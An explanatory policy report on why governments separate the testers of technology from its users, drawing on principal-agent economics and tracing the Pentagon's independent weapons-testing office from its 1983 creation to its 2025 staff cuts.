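# Separating the tester from the user in government technology certification

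## What does it mean to separate the tester from the user, and what is it for?

When a government buys, licenses or adopts a technology, someone has to judge whether it works and is safe. The agency that plans to use the technology can make that judgment itself, or the law can give the job to a separate body. The United States has given this job to a separate body in several fields. A Pentagon office outside the armed services oversees the trials of new weapons, a standards institute certifies the encryption that federal agencies buy, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on medicines that military and veterans' hospitals give their patients. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 left it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones, pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. The NSA has its own uses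 for such models.

All of these arrangements involve four roles. The developer makes the technology. The user is the agency that will deploy it. The tester judges whether the technology works or is safe, even if someone else runs the tests. The deciding authority approves or rejects its purchase, production or use.

The roles can be combined in several ways when a school district buys buses. The manufacturer is the developer, and the district's transport department, which will run the buses, is the user. If the department's mechanics try out a sample bus and the head of transport signs the order, the department is the user, tester and authority. If the school board signs the order on the mechanics' advice, the board is the authority, but the tester still works for the user. The district could instead send the sample to a state inspector, who neither builds buses nor runs them. If it accepts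 the manufacturer's own test certificate, the developer is the tester.

The Pentagon similarly separates the roles in its paperwork. The signature page in DoD's *TEMP Guide 2.1* (2013), which explains how to write the master plan for testing a weapon, has separate lines for the operational test agency and the user's representative. A line further down is for the acquisition executive or, on smaller programs, the "milestone decision authority", who decides whether the program continues.

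### Independent of whom?

Independent testing usually means testing that is independent of the developer. JDN, the Malaysian government's digital department, gives a typical definition in its *Definition of IV&V*. IV&V stands for independent verification and validation, the usual name for outside checking of software. The definition requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the development organization, but does not require independence from the user.

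*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, describes what the review committee called the classical form of IV&V. The checking team is usually a contractor hired by the customer, and sometimes a team from the customer's own organization. The committee's example was the Trident submarine, for which one naval laboratory wrote software and another checked it. Here too, the checker was well separated from the developer but not from the user, because the Navy sails the submarines. The chapter also quotes a stricter definition from NASA headquarters, which requires the checking organization to be "neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software".

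NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) defines an acquirer as whoever specifies the requirements and accepts the finished product. The acquirer may be a different office from the crews who will work with the product. In this report, both count as the user if they belong to the agency that will deploy the technology.

Standards bodies call the two arrangements second-party and third-party conformity assessment. Under Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the assessor "has a user interest in the object", as a purchaser does. Under Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), the assessor has to be independent of both the provider and user interests. The school district's mechanics are a second party, however honest they are,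 and the state inspector is a third party.

### Why a user may test badly

The user has a strong reason to test well, because its own people bear the consequences. But the officials who organize the test have other concerns. For example, a head of transport may need the buses by September. If she argued to the board for the money last winter, a bad test result would make her look foolish and might lose the department the money.

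In *The Internal Organization of Government*, the economist Tirole (1993) gives a defense example, in which a program officer has little reason to pay attention to costs because superiors look at whether programs start and keep going. Tirole argues that officials on fixed salaries work largely for their reputations, so they put their effort into the tasks that the people who can promote them look at. This pattern sustains itself because superiors learn nothing about an official's talent from a task the official ignored, so they disregard results on that task, which makes it rational for the official to ignore it. Tirole also cites an estimate that a US weapons program manager spends 30 to 50 percent of the working day defending the program inside the Pentagon and Congress.

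The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Tirole quotes, observed that agencies with a strong mission give "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. Wilson's examples include diplomats who neglect embassy security and intelligence officers who worry too little about counterintelligence. Looking for reasons not to deploy a system the agency has wanted for years seems like one of those tasks.

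A user may also gain from a flaw that stays secret. An agency that breaks into computers can exploit a weakness in a product until someone repairs it, and a candid test report would get it repaired. This conflict is worse than the head of transport's, because she would still like the brakes fixed after delivery, while the agency would rather the weakness were never fixed. Tirole's analysis of capture, the hold that an interest group gains over an official, suggests why this kind of stake matters. In that analysis, a group has more potential influence when it gains from the official withholding information than when it loses from it.

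### What separation costs

Outside teams are slower, and arranging their access takes work. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the farther a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to arrive. The committee also noted that a company's internal team needs less time to learn the system because more of its people already know it. Under the NASA framework, planners have to set out the outside team's rights to proprietary and classified information and identify the necessary security clearances as early as possible, because clearances take time. Even after this work, the outside team can only make recommendations, and the project's managers decide whether to follow them.

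The evidence on expertise is mixed. According to NASA's software handbook, outside analysts found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA is arguing for its own program in the handbook, so its claim deserves somewhat less weight. But the Air Force also told the National Academies committee that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked, and that developers were more careful simply because those teams were there.

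### What economists have found about separated tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. The employer can pay a commission on measured results. The value of the arrangement is the benefit of the work, minus the worker's cost of effort, minus a charge for risk that rises with the noise in the measurements and with the square of the commission. Effort spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a commission on the measurable task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The paper's leading illustration is teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of drill. A flat wage may be the best contract in such a case.

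The other remedy is to split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best division gives one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives, and the other all the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and no task is shared.

Officials can easily measure whether a project delivers by a given date, but the thoroughness of a search for flaws is very hard to measure, because a clean report can result from either a careless search or a sound product. This reasoning favors putting delivery and testing in different jobs, with little reward for speed in the tester's job. The paper acknowledges that its model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup tasks, and that some tasks, such as producing output and keeping up its quality, cannot always be separated. *Teams versus individual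 accountability* (Corts, 2007) later showed that sharing a poorly measured task among several people can sometimes be the better design. The theory therefore supports separation, but not in every case.

Government officials rarely earn commissions, but *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) contains a related result for people motivated by their reputations. Giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which mission it is pursuing, and specialization strengthens those incentives again. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, summarizes this as "grasp all, lose all". Some pairs of tasks are incompatible, and the paper gives the example of an electricity company that has to sell more power while advising its customers on how to use less.

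A further argument for separation is that two officials can be induced to gather evidence that one would not. Suppose that one official has to look both for reasons to buy a system and for reasons not to, and is rewarded only according to the final decision. Each search takes effort *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the decision is the same as if the official had not searched. The second search can therefore lose the official the reward that the first would have earned. Tirole shows that when *x* is above one half, no reward schedule can get a single official to carry out both searches. Two officials who each search in one direction will do it if each receives *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] when their own side prevails.

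The result depends on the reward being tied to the decision. If officials could be paid directly for each piece of evidence, one official would be enough. Competition also has a defect, since each advocate will withhold evidence that hurts their side. Tirole adds that rival advocates need a referee, as when a prime minister settles a dispute between two ministries. In technology testing, the deciding authority is the referee.

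*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a regulated firm that may collude with its regulators. Splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators leaves each with less discretion to abuse. This benefits the public, provided that the regulators make only "safe" collusive offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. Separation also has drawbacks. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), two regulators produce a less efficient outcome than one, though they also leave the firm less profit from its private information. The paper's explanation for having two is that governments have trouble binding themselves to long-term promises. Tirole warns that when many agencies are in charge of one policy, perhaps nobody is accountable for it.

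### A numerical example

In a hypothetical example, an agency is considering 100 new systems, 30 of which have a serious flaw. The user's own testers know the systems well and find 90 percent of the flaws, or 27. An outside tester finds 60 percent, or 18, and reports every one. If the user's testers also report everything they find, the outside tester is the worse choice.

Now suppose that the user's testers bury a share *b* of what they find. They report 27 × (1 − *b*) flaws, and this equals 18 when *b* is one third. Below one third the district, or the Pentagon, does better with the biased experts. Above it the honest outsider wins. In general the choice flips at

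*b* = 1 − (outsider's detection rate ÷ insider's detection rate).

| Outsider finds | Choice flips when the insider buries |
| --- | --- |
| 45% of flaws | 1 in 2 |
| 60% of flaws | 1 in 3 |
| 80% of flaws | 1 in 9 |

Access to data therefore matters as much as honesty. A user that withholds records from an outside tester can lower the tester's detection rate so far that even a badly biased in-house test looks like the better option.

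Unfamiliarity also produces false alarms. If the outsider wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 sound systems, and a false alarm does as much harm as a missed flaw, the flip point moves from 0.33 to about 0.59. If a missed flaw does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the flip point moves only to about 0.36. Separation is therefore most useful where a missed flaw would do great harm.

A government can also pay for two sets of tests and use both testers. When *b* is one third, each tester reports 18 of the 30 flaws, and if their misses are unrelated, together they report about 25. The example's least realistic assumption is that *b* is constant. The user's testers have the most reason to hide a flaw when a program is late and expensive, so a clean record on small purchases is weak evidence of how they will report on large ones.

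### Five dimensions of independence

Independence from the user comes in degrees, and an organization chart shows only part of it. At the time of the National Academies review, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was outside the Shuttle program and reported to the center's director, but it got part of its money for checking software from the program. The committee therefore distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence. When ISO (2020) revised the international vocabulary of product assessment, it added separate entries for "impartiality", "independence" and "decision". The American cases can be compared on five dimensions.

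| Dimension | What it covers | How a user could undercut it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the hierarchy | Whom the tester answers to, and who can dismiss its head | Put the tester under the official who runs the purchase |
| Control of money and staff | Who sets the tester's budget and picks its people | Cut the budget or reassign the staff |
| Access to data | Whether the tester can get systems, records and clearances without the user's consent | Withhold records or delay clearances |
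| Right to publish | Whether findings reach the legislature or the public without the user's edits | Classify, soften or sit on the report |
| Kind of gate | What the law forbids until the tester has acted | Seek a waiver, or narrow the list of things that need a test |

In the numerical example, hierarchy, money and the right to publish mostly affect the share of flaws a tester suppresses, while access affects the share it finds. The National Academies committee wanted independent teams to give their findings to developers and management at the same time, which leaves nobody in between to soften them. The power to narrow the tester's task also needs a check. In NASA's handbook, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance protects the checkers' independence when a project wants the requirements relaxed.

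A gate is a legal rule that stops purchase, production or use until the tester has acted. It determines whether a reported flaw changes anything. A veto gate requires the tester's approval. For example, the FDA must approve new drugs, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) must approve encryption products for federal agencies. A report gate requires only that the tester report its findings, whatever they are.

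The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983, holds a report gate, meaning that the Pentagon may not go into full production until the Director's report exists. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the report gives the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may still go into full production after a damning report, so the gate's force depends heavily on who gets to read it.

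## How does the Pentagon's weapons-testing office work, and does it make a difference?

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because the officials who oversaw weapons trials were also trying to get the weapons bought. Lawmakers were responding to reports that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and that new weapons had performed poorly in the field, according to *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

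Congress had already tried a milder measure, a 1971 law that required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. According to a National Academies review of defense testing, the Deputy Secretary of Defense then told each service to give its trials to a field command independent of the weapon's developers and eventual users. But these commands answered to their own service's chief of staff, and trials involving several services came under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. In 1983 GAO found that unrealistic conditions and weak analysis raised serious questions about these joint trials, and it thought the program's placement might be partly to blame.

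The usual examples in the case for the office are the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that failed embarrassingly in tests. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites articles on both in *The Atlantic*, from June 1981 and October 1982, so both stories were public before Congress acted. The rifle's troubles were more than a decade old by then, but the gun's early test failures added to the case by suggesting that the problem had persisted. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not cancel the gun until 1985, after Congress had acted.

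There were also complaints that missiles were tested against dummy targets that did not resemble Soviet jets, according to the magazine feature *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. It quotes the Republican senator William Roth on the prevailing attitude: "Buy it now, Band-Aid it later." The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

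Later resistance from the Pentagon is better documented. In 1993 a Defense Department advisory panel concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports and limited the services' discretion. The next year the department proposed legislation to reduce the office's scope and authority. GAO testified against the changes, arguing that they addressed perceived problems rather than documented ones, and Congress did not adopt them.

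### One tank's path through the process

The Army's M1A2 tank went through the process in the 1990s. It was an upgrade of the M1A1, with a separate thermal viewer for the commander and new navigation and command systems.

A weapon first has to be on DOT&E's oversight list. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* covers major defense acquisition programs and lets the Director designate others. In 1996 a program counted as major if the Pentagon expected to spend more than $355 million on its research and testing or more than $2.135 billion on its procurement. The list for operational testing had 309 programs in 2014, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The total list had 173 in 2025, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the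 Pentagon's fast-track buying route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Next, the program office, the service's testers and DOT&E staff together write a master plan that sets out the trials, the resources and the criteria for judging the weapon. A more detailed plan for the operational test follows. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code forbids operational testing of a major program until the Director has approved the plans in writing, including the projected funding. The Director also decides how many units of a new major system the service must buy for the trial.

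The service's own test agency then runs the test. It uses ordinary troops and, where possible, equipment from low-rate initial production, the small batch a factory makes before full-rate production. The contractor's employees may not take part unless the Pentagon plans for them to support the weapon in combat. Computer modeling alone does not count as an operational test.

The M1A2 did badly in its 1993 test. It missed its reliability threshold, suffered too many battery failures and used 15 percent more fuel. The turret and main gun moved without a command, the .50 caliber machine gun fired inadvertently, and hot surfaces burned people who touched them.

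The Director then must report whether the weapon is effective and suitable. An effective weapon lets typical troops accomplish the mission in the conditions they are likely to face. A suitable one is reliable, safe and maintainable enough to keep in the field. The Army's testers considered the M1A2 suitable, but DOT&E did not.

Congress receives the same Director's report, in form and content, as the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary can attach comments but cannot edit it. Section 4171 bars full-rate production until the Secretary and the congressional defense committees have the report, but it does not require the findings to be favorable. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the M1A2 tank in 1994 despite the finding that it was unsuitable.

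The Army considered further testing unnecessary, but DOT&E got it through a letter from the Secretary of Defense that accompanied the report to Congress. In the follow-on test in 1995, the turret again moved by itself and the tank lost power, so the Army suspended the test and changed the design. GAO reported that none of these problems recurred when testing resumed in July 1996. The Army fixed the tank about two years after the decision to produce it in quantity. The Army might eventually have found the faults without DOT&E, but its own testers had already passed the tank.

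### Where the office has a veto

By law, a program cannot begin operational testing until DOT&E approves the test plan, and it cannot enter full-rate production until DOT&E submits a report on the results. Rejecting the test plan also blocks full-rate production, because a program must first complete its operational test.

DOT&E seldom has to use this veto formally, and most of the bargaining happens earlier, while the plans are being drafted. In fiscal years 2010 to 2014 it approved 620 master plans and operational test plans and disapproved 14, according to GAO. Some of the 14 were for systems that were not ready for testing, and in one case the program had sent the wrong version.

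DOT&E has also used the report gate as a bargaining tool. The Navy wanted to put the first version of its P-8A patrol aircraft into full-rate production, but it had postponed a major capability to the second version: searching wide areas of ocean for submarines. DOT&E considered the test plan for the second version inadequate and told the Navy it would not submit its report on the first version until the second had an approved test plan. The Navy agreed to a more rigorous plan and got its production decision on schedule. When a testing office controls the timing of a required report, it has something close to a temporary veto.

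The gates do not cover low-rate production, however. In March 2014, the Marine Corps got approval to start building a new radar without an approved master plan and with the radar's reliability problems unresolved. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, the Director has to report only "as soon as practicable" afterward.

A separate rule, section 4172, covers live-fire testing. Congress added it in 1986 after unrealistic tests of the M2 Bradley fighting vehicle. Testers must fire likely enemy munitions at a vehicle loaded with the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat, early enough for engineers to correct the design. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on these tests, and lets the Secretary waive them by certifying that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The President can suspend the rule in wartime.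 A 1994 law moved oversight of live-fire tests to DOT&E.

### How separate is the office?

DOT&E is not a third party as standards bodies define the term, because it belongs to the department that will use the weapons. Its Director advises the Secretary of Defense. The President can dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

DOT&E is separate from the parts of the department that develop and buy weapons. Under section 139, the President appoints the Director from civilian life, without regard to political affiliation, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval. The Director and staff are independent of all the department's acquisition officials. They may advise on developmental testing, the engineering checks made while a weapon is being developed, but may not run it. The services must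 also give the Director access to their records and data and allow observers at their tests, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the section.

The test agencies are in a more awkward position because their officers belong to the service that wants the weapon, and GAO describes the agencies as representing customers such as the combat units that will use it. But they are outside the program office, and they often want harder tests than the program manager does. Their staff told GAO for its 1997 study that it was easier to take positions unpopular with the acquisition community when DOT&E separately supported them. Their commanders, including the Air Force commander, who criticized DOT&E's oversight of several weapons, also favored keeping an independent office above them.

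In terms of the earlier numerical example, this arrangement tries to keep the insiders' high detection rate while reducing the share of flaws they bury. The testing of Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft, shows why a second reader helps. When hills blocked its radar, the Air Force testers wanted to write "nothing significant to report". DOT&E objected that the radar could not see anything. The Air Force rated the system "suitable with deficiencies", while DOT&E concluded "as tested is unsuitable".

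DOT&E's small staff limits how closely it can oversee programs. Between 1990 and 1997, its authorized positions for operational testing fell from 48 to 41, while the number of programs it had to oversee rose from 186 to 219. From 1995, its staff also sat on the program managers' working teams, which helped them catch problems early but put them under pressure to agree. One staff member told GAO of being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that DOT&E's representatives not vote on these teams, to preserve their independence.

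### Does it change the weapons?

The evidence suggests that DOT&E changes the tests and sometimes the weapons, but has less influence on whether the Pentagon buys them. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapons and found that the office had some impact on testing but minimal impact on major production decisions. The testing the office oversaw was still methodologically inadequate, and GAO warned that the results tended to overstate the weapons' likely performance in combat.

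The 1997 study was more favorable. GAO examined 13 weapon systems, reviewed test plans and reports, and used structured questionnaires to interview 12 DOT&E staff members and 27 from the services' test agencies. The table gives counts of the effects GAO reported.

| Effect of DOT&E | Systems (of 13) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More testing | 8 | The Air Force had to test a brigade airdrop from the C-17 transport before full-rate production |
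| More realistic tests | 9 | Ship crews, rather than support personnel, operated the Tomahawk missile system |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | Service personnel replaced the contractor in extracting data from the AWACS radar aircraft |
| A conclusion that differed from the service's | 5 | DOT&E found Joint STARS unsuitable |
| Follow-on tests | 6 | The Army tested the M1A2 again |

The C-17 test revealed that when the aircraft flew in close formation, turbulence in their wake could make paratroopers' parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. The Air Force had wanted to leave the question until after the production decision. By 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops of troops from C-17s in close formation. The spacing needed between aircraft stretched a strategic airdrop to two and a half hours, while the Army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes.

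Extra testing can also help a weapon's supporters. DOT&E insisted that the Army test its new Longbow Apache helicopter alongside the older model. The new model scored 300 kills to the older one's 75 and had no friendly-fire incidents, while the older one had 34.

GAO chose these 13 cases only from large programs that DOT&E and the lead test agency said the office had affected, so they cannot show how often DOT&E makes a difference. GAO also acknowledged that it could not tell whether the additional tests were worth their time and cost, or whether the prospect of DOT&E's scrutiny led the services to plan better tests.

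The clearest example of a fault that DOT&E helped to expose is in the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's 1993 operational test, but it considered technical tests sufficient and did not plan another operational test until 1998, over a year after the start of full-rate production. DOT&E insisted on one before the production decision and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, in case rough handling affected their reliability.

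Some of the missiles the soldiers had carried did not leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The Army traced the failure to the wiring harness of an external restraining pin and redesigned it. A test that took missiles straight from their crates might well have missed this flaw. The Army's own test agency had also demanded an operational test, to check the reliability of the launch unit, so DOT&E does not deserve all the credit. But the episode is good evidence that operational testing is valuable, since the Army had been relying on technical tests.

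DOT&E has had less success at stopping purchases. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of Joint STARS after it had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and it approved the C-17 despite immature software and the failed airdrop objectives. DOT&E did better with the sensor fuzed weapon, a cluster munition for attacking armored vehicles. The Air Force declared the weapon suitable and effective after tests that ended in 1992, but DOT&E insisted on a second round before full-rate production. In 1996 DOT&E found it effective when released at low altitude in level flight or a shallow dive.

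DOT&E also had less power after the production decision. The services disputed its authority to approve follow-on test plans, and the law did not require a detailed report to Congress on whether the fixes had worked. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require both the approval and the report. The Pentagon agreed only in part, saying that DOT&E's annual report already covered follow-on results.

### Does it cause delay and extra cost?

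The services have long complained that DOT&E demands more testing than they need or can afford. The House Armed Services Committee took up the complaint and asked GAO to study how operational testing "may unnecessarily increase schedule and cost". POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again* called another such study unnecessary.

For its 2015 study, GAO asked service officials which programs had significant disputes with DOT&E from fiscal year 2010 through 2014. They named 42 of 454, or about 9 percent. GAO then examined ten that it considered among the most serious.

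| Program | What DOT&E wanted | Cost or delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVN 78 aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion test before the first deployment | 1 to 6 months' delay; unresolved in 2015 |
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | An unmanned ship for tests against incoming missiles | $320–470 million, perhaps $230 million of it recoverable; unresolved in 2015 |
| F-35 fighter | Better facilities for testing against current threats | About $491 million, from outside the program |
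| Enhanced Combat Helmet | Tests to a new common standard | About 12 months and $2 million, partly for other reasons |
| Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar | Tests of the version that would make up 80 percent of production | About 2 years' delay, from the design change and other program decisions |
| Joint Assault Bridge | At least 65 launch-and-recovery cycles instead of 36, plus new live-fire tests | $7.2 million to convert a vehicle; possible delay |
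| Paladin howitzer | Better protection for the crew | $1.6 million for five armor kits |
| P-8A patrol aircraft | Broader anti-submarine tests | More test funding; no production delay |
| Long-range air-defense radar | A reliability target that the Air Force could justify and test | No reported cost; a delayed request for proposals |
| Biometrics database | An operational test, where the Army had planned none | A limited amount of reallocated money |

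GAO found that DOT&E had valid and substantive concerns in all ten cases. This is fairly strong evidence against the complaint, because the services had nominated the programs. The destroyer and the fighter account for over $800 million, and the helmet, bridge and howitzer together for about $11 million. The F-35 money also paid for equipment that other aircraft programs will use. But GAO did not put a dollar value on the benefits, so its figures don't show whether the most expensive tests were worth it.

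DOT&E argues that testing mostly gets blamed for problems it reveals. In a 2014 briefing, the office said that "it is not testing per se that causes a delay", Inside Defense reported. The briefing covered 115 programs, 34 of which had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach, meaning cost growth so large that the law requires a formal review. Of those 34, 82 percent had programmatic problems and 68 percent had manufacturing, software or integration problems, compared with 54 and 47 percent of the other 81 (DOT&E, 2014).

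An outside assessment from 2011 is more persuasive than DOT&E's defense of itself. The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned the assessment, and the complaints had come from the acquisition community. It found no significant evidence that testers typically impose unplanned requirements, costs or delays on programs.

The complaint persists partly because each program must by law pay for operational testing from its own budget, and most of that spending comes late in development, when research funds are running low. DOT&E estimated in 2011, from 78 programs, that operational testing adds about 1 percent to the cost of acquiring a weapon. If a test reveals a serious flaw, the program may also have to pay for production delays and for refitting the weapons it has already built.

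## What happened when the Pentagon cut its own testing office?

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within seven days. He could not change the laws that govern the office, so far fewer people still had to approve test plans and report on weapons before full-rate production. In July 2026, the office removed its annual reports from its public website.

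### Earlier fights over the annual report

The Pentagon had targeted the annual report before, keeping it off its public website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Reporters and the public could still get a printed copy. The Center for Public Integrity quoted Tom Christie, who directed the office from July 2001 to January 2005, as saying the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie later favored putting the reports back online and noted that the law already let the office put sensitive details in a classified version.

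In December 2021 the press reported another plan to limit disclosure, under which officials and lawmakers would get a detailed version of the report and the public a vaguer one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to reverse the decision, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. One of these attempts came under a Republican president and the other under a Democrat, so the dislike of bad publicity is not limited to one party.

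### Golden Dome

The 2025 cuts followed a dispute over Golden Dome, President Trump's planned network of ground- and space-based sensors and interceptors to shield the United States from missiles. A program counts as major, and so comes under DOT&E oversight, if its research costs more than $525 million or its procurement more than $3 billion, in 2020 dollars. Trump put Golden Dome's cost at $175 billion, so adding it to the oversight list should have been routine.

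At the end of April 2025, the testing office sent senior officials a memo placing the Golden Dome program under its oversight. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites anonymous sources who said officials worried that the testers would slow the program and raise its cost, and took the matter to the White House. One source recalled hearing that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

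CNN's Natasha Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked DOT&E for a meeting days after the oversight memo. DOGE's representatives seemed surprised by how much of the office's work the law required. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a part in Golden Dome. Hegseth ordered the cuts about a month after the memo.

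The evidence that Golden Dome caused the cuts is this timing and the accounts of anonymous officials, some of whom called it the final provocation on top of long-running friction between the office and the services. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and was meant to remove redundancies. Hegseth cited an internal review, and the department acknowledged in an August 2025 letter that DOGE took part in it. As of May 2026, the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Golden Dome probably contributed to the decision, but no published document connects the two.

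### What the memorandum ordered

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to stop all "non-statutory or redundant functions" at once. Civilians who lost their positions would get layoff notices within seven days and go on paid leave, as would everyone in the office who belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. Civilians on the payroll of the Army, Navy or Air Force would return to those departments. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense would review the request.

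Hegseth also replaced Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting director since January, with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, who would "perform the duties" of the Director. The legal rules on appointing and dismissing a Director did little to protect an office without a confirmed one. Hegseth could put an official from one of the services in charge with a paragraph in a memo.

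He expected to save more than $300 million a year, out of a budget of roughly $377 million. Even dismissing 90 people who each cost $250,000 a year would save only about $23 million, so nearly all of the saving had to come from outside contracts, which paid for much of the office's technical expertise.

### The arguments over the cuts

The department's main argument was that DOT&E duplicated the work of others, such as the services' own testers. Officials also wanted speed, and Hegseth said in a video that the change would let the services "go faster". In a speech that November, he defended his wider overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Presumably he meant that troops are also in danger when a weapon they need arrives late.

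Some former officials sympathized with parts of this. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, one said the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services had a robust testing system of their own. The official thought a change in testing standards would be more worrying, but Hegseth had not ordered one. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, said that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He considered the office valuable but burdensome, praised its contractors' engineering talent, and said that Congress saw it as an honest broker.

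Others were much more critical. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, the acquisition chief under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test center had enough influence to get problems fixed on its own. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in Trump's first term, did not think 30 people could do everything the law required. The 2024 annual report alone was 498 pages long.

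The claim that the office was redundant fits poorly with its record, since DOT&E had found the M1A2 tank and Joint STARS unsuitable when the services' own testers had not. Those testers had also valued its backing when they took unpopular positions, so cutting the office may make them less candid. This doesn't refute Kendall's point, because an office can catch serious flaws and still do some work that it could drop. The department might have made a good case for a smaller cut if it had published its review.

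### How many people did the office lose?

News reports and official documents give different figures for the office's staff before the cut, so estimates of the cut's size vary.

| Starting figure | What it counts | Cut to | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94 | Staff in place: 82 civilians and 12 military | 46 | 51% |
| 126 | Authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled | 30 | 76% |
| 118 | Civilian employees, as CBS News reported | 30 | 75% |
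| 89 | Authorized civilian positions, adding up GAO's figures by area | 30 | 66% |

The figure of 94 comes from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The target of 46 in that count is the sum of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, though the memo can also be read as including the executive among the 30 civilians. The figure of 126 comes from GAO's briefing slides. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 20 of those positions were vacant.

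The totals of 94 and 126 differ mainly because the first is a count of people, including soldiers, and the second is a count of civilian jobs, including empty ones. GAO also gives the number of authorized positions as 126 in one place and 89 in another, which is harder to explain. Some totals may include the civilians on the services' payrolls, whom Hegseth sent back, but this is a guess.

None of these figures includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that there were between 100 and 200. If there were 150, the middle of that range, the office went from about 244 people to 46, a cut of 81 percent. This is close to the 80 percent Zacharias estimated.

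GAO broke down the authorized civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

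The office got back 15 positions, and 10 of them went to space and cyber. Cyber assessment nearly returned to its old size. The land warfare team, which covers weapons such as tanks and rifles, had 5 positions, down from 19.

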